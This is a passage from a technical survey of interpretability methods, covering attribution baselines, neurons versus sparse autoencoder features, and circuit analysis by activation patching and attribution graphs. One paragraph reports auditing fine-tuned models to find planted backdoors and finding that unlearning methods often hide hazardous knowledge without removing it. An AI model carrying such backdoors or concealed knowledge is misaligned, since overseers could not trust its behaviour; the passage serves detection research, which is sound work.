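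Integrated gradients passed the constant-shift test with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data, but failed with a baseline of zeros. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the attribution maps for both baselines.

The formula depends on the baseline only through the path, so the scores stay the same if the baseline shifts along with the input. In the new units, the old baseline of $(0, 0)$ is $(1, 1)$, and using it gives 3 and 3 again, while a baseline of zeros gives 3 and 2. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property among its axioms as affine scale invariance. This defence works when the researcher knows what "no signal" means in the data, as with a black image. It helps less with token vectors, where it is sensible to try several baselines and rely only on the scores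 that stay similar across them.

### Disagreement and impossibility

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the inputs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. If a researcher picks a method by habit, that choice may therefore determine which inputs seem important.

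Sarpong and Commey defend the methods by arguing that each measures something different. As the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example shows, two methods can disagree and both be correct by their own definitions. They recommend that every study report its baseline, output and other assumptions. The different definitions explain the disagreement, but a conclusion that only one method supports is still weak for someone who has no reason to prefer that method's definition.

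Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more fundamental limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. For sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds when an input changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

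For example, the earlier function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ has only one input, so completeness forces a score of 1 at $x = 2$, where the output is flat. A function that rose to 5 and was falling through 1 at $x = 2$ would also give $x$ a score of 1. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score whether raising $x$ would increase the output, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

The score correctly measures the total change from the baseline. The theorem shows that the scores can mislead, but not how often they do on trained networks. Sarpong and Commey see the choice of axioms as a modelling decision, which leaves the user to decide what the score should mean. For a specific question, such as whether a different name would change the answer, it is safer to change the name and rerun the model.

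### Long outputs and reasoning text

A language model's answer is a series of predictions, one for each token. Attributing a 500-token answer to the tokens of a 200-token prompt produces 100,000 scores, not counting the effect of earlier answer tokens on later ones. That effect is especially important in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a fact in the prompt may influence the answer only through one of those steps.

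*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, a method that connects the prompt and the generated text in a graph so that credit can pass through the intermediate steps. The paper tests attributions by deleting the highest-scoring sentences first and tracking how quickly the probability of the original output falls. On 500 examples from two question-answering datasets, CAGE beat direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 comparisons, which covered five underlying attribution methods, two models and two metrics. The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. On mathematics problems, with four models of 3 to 8 billion weights, the average improvement was 16% and the largest was 37%.

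This is good evidence that ignoring the intermediate steps loses information, but weaker evidence that the resulting explanations are accurate, because the percentages compare one method with another and the models are small.

Sentences are often a more useful unit than tokens in reasoning text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used several methods to find sentences with outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. Each method typically picked out sentences in which the model makes a plan or goes back on an earlier step. A researcher can use such a result to decide which parts of a long transcript to read first.

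Deletion tests are harder to interpret on generated text, because a model can fill in deleted information from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes tests on short biographies in which the researchers deleted the sentences that a method had selected as important and had the model write again. A second model then judged whether the new text still supported the original statement. The deletions had a limited effect for every method, for the reason above. A small effect may therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentences or that the model could supply the fact without them. The results also depended on the measure of success, as methods that match words did better when the researchers scored the similarity of the texts.

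*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and that the changes must resemble inputs from training. By this standard, gradient methods fail the first requirement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people care about whole words. Deletion methods fail the second because text with parts missing is unlike normal text. It proposes training models on masked text from the start, which doesn't help with existing models. For those, replacing a phrase with a natural alternative is usually a better check than deleting it.

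### What attribution can settle

Attribution is most useful for generating hypotheses that a researcher can test by editing the input. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the word "charles" contributed to the prediction that the answer would be yes or no. A name should be irrelevant to that prediction, so the network had probably learned an accidental pattern from its training data. Swapping in other names would test this without any need to examine activations.

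Attribution is also useful for debugging a single prediction. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, the same researchers noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's design that stopped information about neighbouring atoms from mixing properly. The scores showed where to look for the flaw but did not identify it. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for this kind of debugging, for initial audits, and for deciding which cases deserve closer study.

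A low score is a poor reason to rule out a cue, since the choice of baseline may hide the cue's effect. The scores also don't show how inputs combine. The functions $xy$ and $1.5x + y$ both equal 6 at $(2, 3)$, and integrated gradients gives them the same scores, 3 and 3. Setting $x$ to zero distinguishes them, because $xy$ falls to 0 and $1.5x + y$ falls only to 3. So this question, too, can be answered with more experiments on the input alone.

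Feature attribution is not enough for some questions about mechanism. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input always receive the same scores, however differently they compute it. Shapley values that use only a model's outputs also have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it desirable because credit for an output shouldn't depend on irrelevant design details. But it also means that no refinement of these methods can show whether a model recalled a fact or worked it out, if both processes would always give the same answers. To distinguish them, a researcher has to measure or change something inside the network, for instance with attribution patching, which uses gradients to score internal components instead of inputs.

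## Which unit should be analysed: neurons, directions or learned features?

The unit of analysis limits what a white-box method can find. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the possible units, called mediators because they carry the effect of an input to the output.

### How the units compare

Mueller and colleagues want an explanation to use few units (sparsity), hold for many kinds of input (generality), cover the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and be faithful to the model. Small units tend to give sparser and more selective explanations, while large units tend to give more general ones.

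The units also differ in how much work they take. The counts below are for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers.

| Unit | How many to search | Can a person label it? | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 36 | Rarely, because it carries many kinds of information | Nothing |
| Attention head | Typically a few dozen per layer | Sometimes | Nothing |
| Neuron | 442,368 | Disputed | Nothing |
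| Direction found by a probe | Unlimited | Yes, since the examples define it | Labelled examples |
| Feature learned by an SAE | As many as the researcher chooses | Usually | Many activations and the computation to train the SAE |

Whole layers are easy to search but reveal little. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so replacing a layer's entire output with its value from another prompt gives the same answer as running that other prompt. Mueller and colleagues recommend layers for narrowing a search, or for editing, where a researcher may not need to know how the layer works. Attention heads suit questions about how information moves between positions, but each head outputs a vector with many dimensions, which is hard to summarise in a phrase.

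A researcher can test every neuron in turn. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, reports such a test on Qwen3-8B. The test added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, then subtracted it in a separate run, and asked the model "Who are you?" in both cases. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Adding one neuron's vector made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." The test used a single prompt and very strong steering, so it is better evidence that an exhaustive search is feasible than of what each neuron normally does. Searching every combination of neurons is not feasible, since even 40 neurons form more than a trillion sets.

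A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or of the dimensions of the residual stream. There are infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs a method to select one. Probes use labelled examples, and SAEs use a training objective. In both cases the weights come from outside the network, so the network may not use the selected direction.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. When that neuron activates, a researcher can't tell which of the three caused the activation.

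The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose that a network has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$ and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are present together, the activations are $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features show up at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

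Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once. In this example, the first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither neuron has a clear meaning by itself. Each feature does have a clear direction, but a researcher would have to find it, usually without knowing in advance what the features are.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

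A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large collection of activations. It consists of an encoder and a decoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the encoder as

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and $g$ is a function that traditionally sets negative values to zero. The list $f$ is several times longer than $x$, but most of its entries are zero for any one input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

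$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions. Designers usually fix the length of each column at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

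Training needs no labels. Afterwards a person or, more often, a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a short description of it.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than the values at one point. Circuit researchers use transcoders to trace how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

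### Faults of learned features

The training objective rewards sparsity, but a sparser solution is not always more meaningful. Suppose that the activation for the word "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ for "starts with S" and $v$ for "snake". An SAE could use one feature for each direction, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also reconstruct the activation equally well with a single feature that points along $u + v$ and has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training favours the solution with the lower penalty, so the "starts with S" feature fails to activate on "snake", a fault called absorption. Anyone who used that feature to detect words that start with S would miss some of them, and could not tell this from the feature's description.

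Splitting occurs when a researcher trains a larger dictionary and a broad feature, such as one for animals, breaks up into narrower ones for dogs and cats. This can be useful because the dictionary's size then controls the level of detail. But it also makes a claim like "the model has a feature for animals" depend partly on the chosen size. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, meaning that a second training run that starts from different random numbers can produce different features. They also list features that never activate and features that duplicate each other.

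The reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part may matter to the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of one of the best SAEs then available. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was a rough extrapolation, and designs have changed since, but as Bushnaq points out, a small rise in loss (the model's average prediction error) can still hide a large drop in ability. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computation to achieve.

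The computation needed to train SAEs is a smaller problem than it used to be. An SAE describes one place in one model, so a new model needs a new set, but Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers ready-made SAEs and transcoders from Google DeepMind for the Gemma 3 models. Arora and colleagues point out that the extra computation learned features require is still a problem for researchers who want to follow a model through training.

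### Do learned features help with real tasks?

If SAE features match a model's own concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should do well when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets. They compared probes on SAE features with ordinary methods in settings with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. But when the researchers chose the most promising method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the ordinary options did not consistently improve the results.

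Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes beat probes on SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems with measurable results. Arora and colleagues also observe that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries, citing Kantamneni's study and the steering benchmark AxBench.

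Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that these tests use SAEs for the wrong purpose. When a researcher already has labels for a property, a probe can be trained directly on it, while an SAE has to represent everything in the activations. An SAE should be more useful when nobody knows which property to label, which is also how Mueller and colleagues explain the popularity of SAEs. For example, a researcher could collect a model's good and bad answers, find the features that are more active on the bad ones, and read their descriptions for ideas about what went wrong.

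The reply explains the negative results well, but it doesn't establish that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAE features on discovery tasks, such as finding mislabelled data and accidental correlations, and simpler methods gave similar results. Other groups continue to develop SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, for instance, included preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs.

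### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs rested partly on the belief that neurons are a poor unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The secretaries near the cars", it should match the verb to "secretaries". They ranked the units in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the preference for the correct verb, set all but the highest-ranked units to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained.

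Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a small advantage with integrated gradients, but it disappeared with RelP, an attribution method that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for each input. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely.

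So some of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from comparing them with the wrong part of the MLP. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than the dimensions of the output vector because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. It doesn't apply such a function to the output dimensions. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and success on it doesn't show that most neurons are easy to label.

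*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes that broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would read the car feature from that combination of neurons. Cammarata now says that none do, and that nobody appears to have published a second example.

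InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to consist almost entirely of uninterpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The size comparison is the essay's most relevant test of superposition, because under superposition a smaller network should mix more unrelated things together. The smaller networks instead used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

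Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

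Models, tools and the idea of what counts as one job have all changed since then. One neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as a single job that grew, while a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such decisions and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

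*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more exact measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised loss by 2.9%. Most of the neurons had either one function or one that clearly mattered most. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare "tornado" function.

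Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This result is stronger evidence than the 95% accuracy because it tests whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that affect the rest of the network.

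### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most earlier work labelled neurons by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at the output vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", which is part of the program's name (John the Ripper) and the name of the Gospel's author. A description based on the prompts would make this neuron look polysemantic, and the automated description they checked doesn't mention John.

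In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, so a researcher could seldom change a fact through a single neuron. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read how the model recalled it.

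In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and what they add to the output, without training anything. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

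The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had planted, such as backdoors. Neurons are convenient for this because ordinary fine-tuning changes their weights but keeps the same set of neurons, whereas an SAE trained on the original model may not describe the fine-tuned one well. The same approach suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

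### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's sparsity measurements come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

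In the same post, inneratom-ai questions the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but they also left intact a shared expert that is always active. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on token identity.

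These results are a serious problem for anyone hoping to understand everything a large model does on a given token, but they matter less for narrower questions. Preserving the model's predictions on all kinds of text may take hundreds of thousands of neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 to explain one preference. The results also measure how many neurons matter, not whether a person can label them, so they don't directly test Cammarata's 90% figure.

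testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts used. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The 95% detection accuracy is particularly open to this objection, because a random passage is unlikely to resemble a neuron's topic and even a vague description could tell the two apart. Passages that nearly match the description would be a better test. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies to the 2.9%, which would be easier to judge as a loss of training computation.

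### Matching the unit to the question

Probes remain the best choice for a known property with labelled examples, because they beat SAE features in the 2025 tests and trained classifiers usually beat neurons in Shone and Dunlap's tests. Neurons are a reasonable substitute when there are no labels.

When researchers don't know what to look for in an open model, evidence as of late 2026 favours starting with its neurons, especially to find out what fine-tuning changed. Using neurons requires no extra training, researchers can search all of them, and they are part of the network's own computation. Descriptions of neurons are not part of that computation, so they still need testing with interventions. The evidence is recent, and much of it comes from one company and two blog posts.

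Neurons exist only in the MLPs. The residual stream and the outputs of attention heads have no such natural units, so directions and SAE features are needed there. An SAE is most attractive when someone has already released one for the model. Since its features depend on the dictionary size and the random seed, a researcher should check that an important finding also appears with a second SAE. Attention heads are the natural unit for studying how information moves between tokens, while whole layers are enough for a first search or for choosing where to edit.

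## When is circuit analysis worth its cost?

Circuit analysis tries to work out which components carry out a behaviour and what each one passes to the next. A list of important neurons or attention heads would not show how they work together. Finding a full circuit takes a lot of work, but the basic experiment, activation patching, takes little and often answers the question by itself.

### Activation patching step by step

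A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the components behind this choice, a researcher would:

1. Write a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only in the detail under study. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Choose a measure of the behaviour. The usual one is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
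4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run. Everything after that component is recalculated.
5. Work out how much of the clean behaviour has returned.

The last step uses a normalised recovery score:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $d$ is the logit difference in each run. Suppose that it is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch. Then $R = (2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$, so this component restores three quarters of the behaviour. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect.

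You can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one to see how much damage it does. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing and corrupting one destroys the answer.

Replacing an attention head's output affects every later component that takes it as input. Path patching is more precise because it sends the replacement value only along chosen connections and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers can use it to tell whether a head affects the model's output directly or through another head.

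### What to put in place of the original value

An ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice changes what the experiment measures. For example, a head might output 7 on the clean prompt, 5 on average over similar prompts, and 3 on the corrupted prompt.

| Ablation | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes everything, including what the head outputs on every prompt |
| Mean | 5 | Removes only what is particular to this prompt |
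| Resampled | 3 | Removes what is particular to this prompt and adds information from another |

Zero ablation can cause damage unrelated to the task, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's usual output. Mean ablation preserves information that is constant across prompts, so a head that always signals "a name comes next" on the Mary and John prompts would still do so. Zero ablation is therefore better for studying why the model predicts a name at all, and mean ablation for studying how it picks the right one.

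Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resampled ablation can give very different results. In their example, a model names which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Using resampled values instead gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered with that sport.

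### A circuit found by hand

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, the Mary and John task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

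They used path patching to work backwards from the output:

1. They patched each head's direct path to the logits, using prompts with three unrelated names as the corrupted version. Three late heads contributed most to the right answer. These "name movers" attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to.
2. They then looked for the reason that the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, turned up four earlier heads that reduce attention to "John".
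3. Patching the inputs to those four heads led to still earlier heads that detect a repeated name and pass on its position.

The model finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and copies the other name. The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group makes the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found another group of heads by accident when they ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads took over the copying. Someone who had started with this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

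To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference, which measures only the model's preference between the two names. This result also depends on the MLPs, which they left intact. The model could not do the task without any MLPs after the first layer.

A harder test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and check that both change in the same way. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but it did worse when they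 removed further heads from both circuit and model. Several circuits can fit the same data, so a high score for one doesn't rule out the others.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model assign a higher probability to the wrong name 23% of the time, while with an added sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

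It is hard to estimate how many hours of human work such a study takes. Each round of patching produces a few candidate heads, and each head needs its own experiments to find out what it does. Wang and colleagues left out some of their planned checks for lack of time, even though their model had only 144 heads.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the manual process as three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a measure, choose the units, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, replacing the value on one connection at a time with its value from the corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection for good if

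$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the circuit so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without this connection, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher one gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections when tested on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

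The results depended heavily on the corrupted data and the measure. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts (resampling), but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Miller and colleagues found that, in one of these programs, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. ACDC therefore deletes the connection under resampling, which preserves the position information, but keeps it under zero ablation, which removes that information. The reference circuit had assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit defined by resampling instead, ACDC recovered it perfectly too.

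ACDC needs a run of the model, or forward pass, for every connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once from gradients. For a connection with value $e$ and a measure $L$, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is the change in the connection's value multiplied by how steeply the measure responds to that value. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values. One backward pass, which calculates gradients from the output back to the input, gives the slope for every connection.

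| Method | Cost of scoring 32,000 connections on one pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | About 32,000 forward passes |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,000 forward passes, repeated for each threshold |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | A few times as much, depending on the number of points |

Like other gradient-based estimates, this one is zero wherever the measure is flat around the clean value, even if the full replacement would change the output a lot. Averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted values, as integrated gradients does, corrects this error.

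Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared attribution patching's estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were typically about double the real values. Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so inaccurate estimates can still separate important connections from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better in their test than attribution patching alone.

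### Attribution graphs

These methods usually return a diagram of heads and MLP blocks, and someone still has to work out what each one does. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits from learned features, which are easier to label. They trained transcoders whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, then replaced the model's MLPs with them. With this replacement, a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

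A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and add an "error node" wherever the transcoders fail to reproduce an MLP's output. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
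3. They remove features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
4. They label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the result by suppressing groups in the original model.

For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, showed two main routes. One estimates the size of the sum, the other works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so this account is incomplete.

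A graph explains more when a person reads more of it. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only routes from prompt to answer that pass entirely through features. In another example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

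Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions with real interventions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. That is high enough to make a graph a useful source of hypotheses, but each important link still needs its own test. Because the graphs treat attention as fixed, they also can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In the Mary and John task, a graph would therefore leave out the main step, in which attention heads select the right name.

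Researchers from five organisations have since reproduced the method on open models. In their joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe a graph as an "execution trace" of a single prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas graphs of the same task show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. The review also reports that error nodes are often so common that they block the path a researcher wants to trace.

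Most of the computation happens before the first graph is made. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Saving the activations of Llama-1B, a small model, for a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes, although researchers can avoid this by keeping only a small part at a time. Once a model has transcoders, making a graph takes very little computation. The free library in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) produces graphs for popular open models, and users had made more than 7,000 on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review. Reading the graphs is the slow part. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic way of grouping features good enough to replace their own judgement.

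### How stable are the results?

Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. The original 87% came from mean-ablating heads at particular token positions. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating the connections outside it is arguably a fairer test. Ablating those connections raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used resampled ablation instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every token position instead of particular ones.

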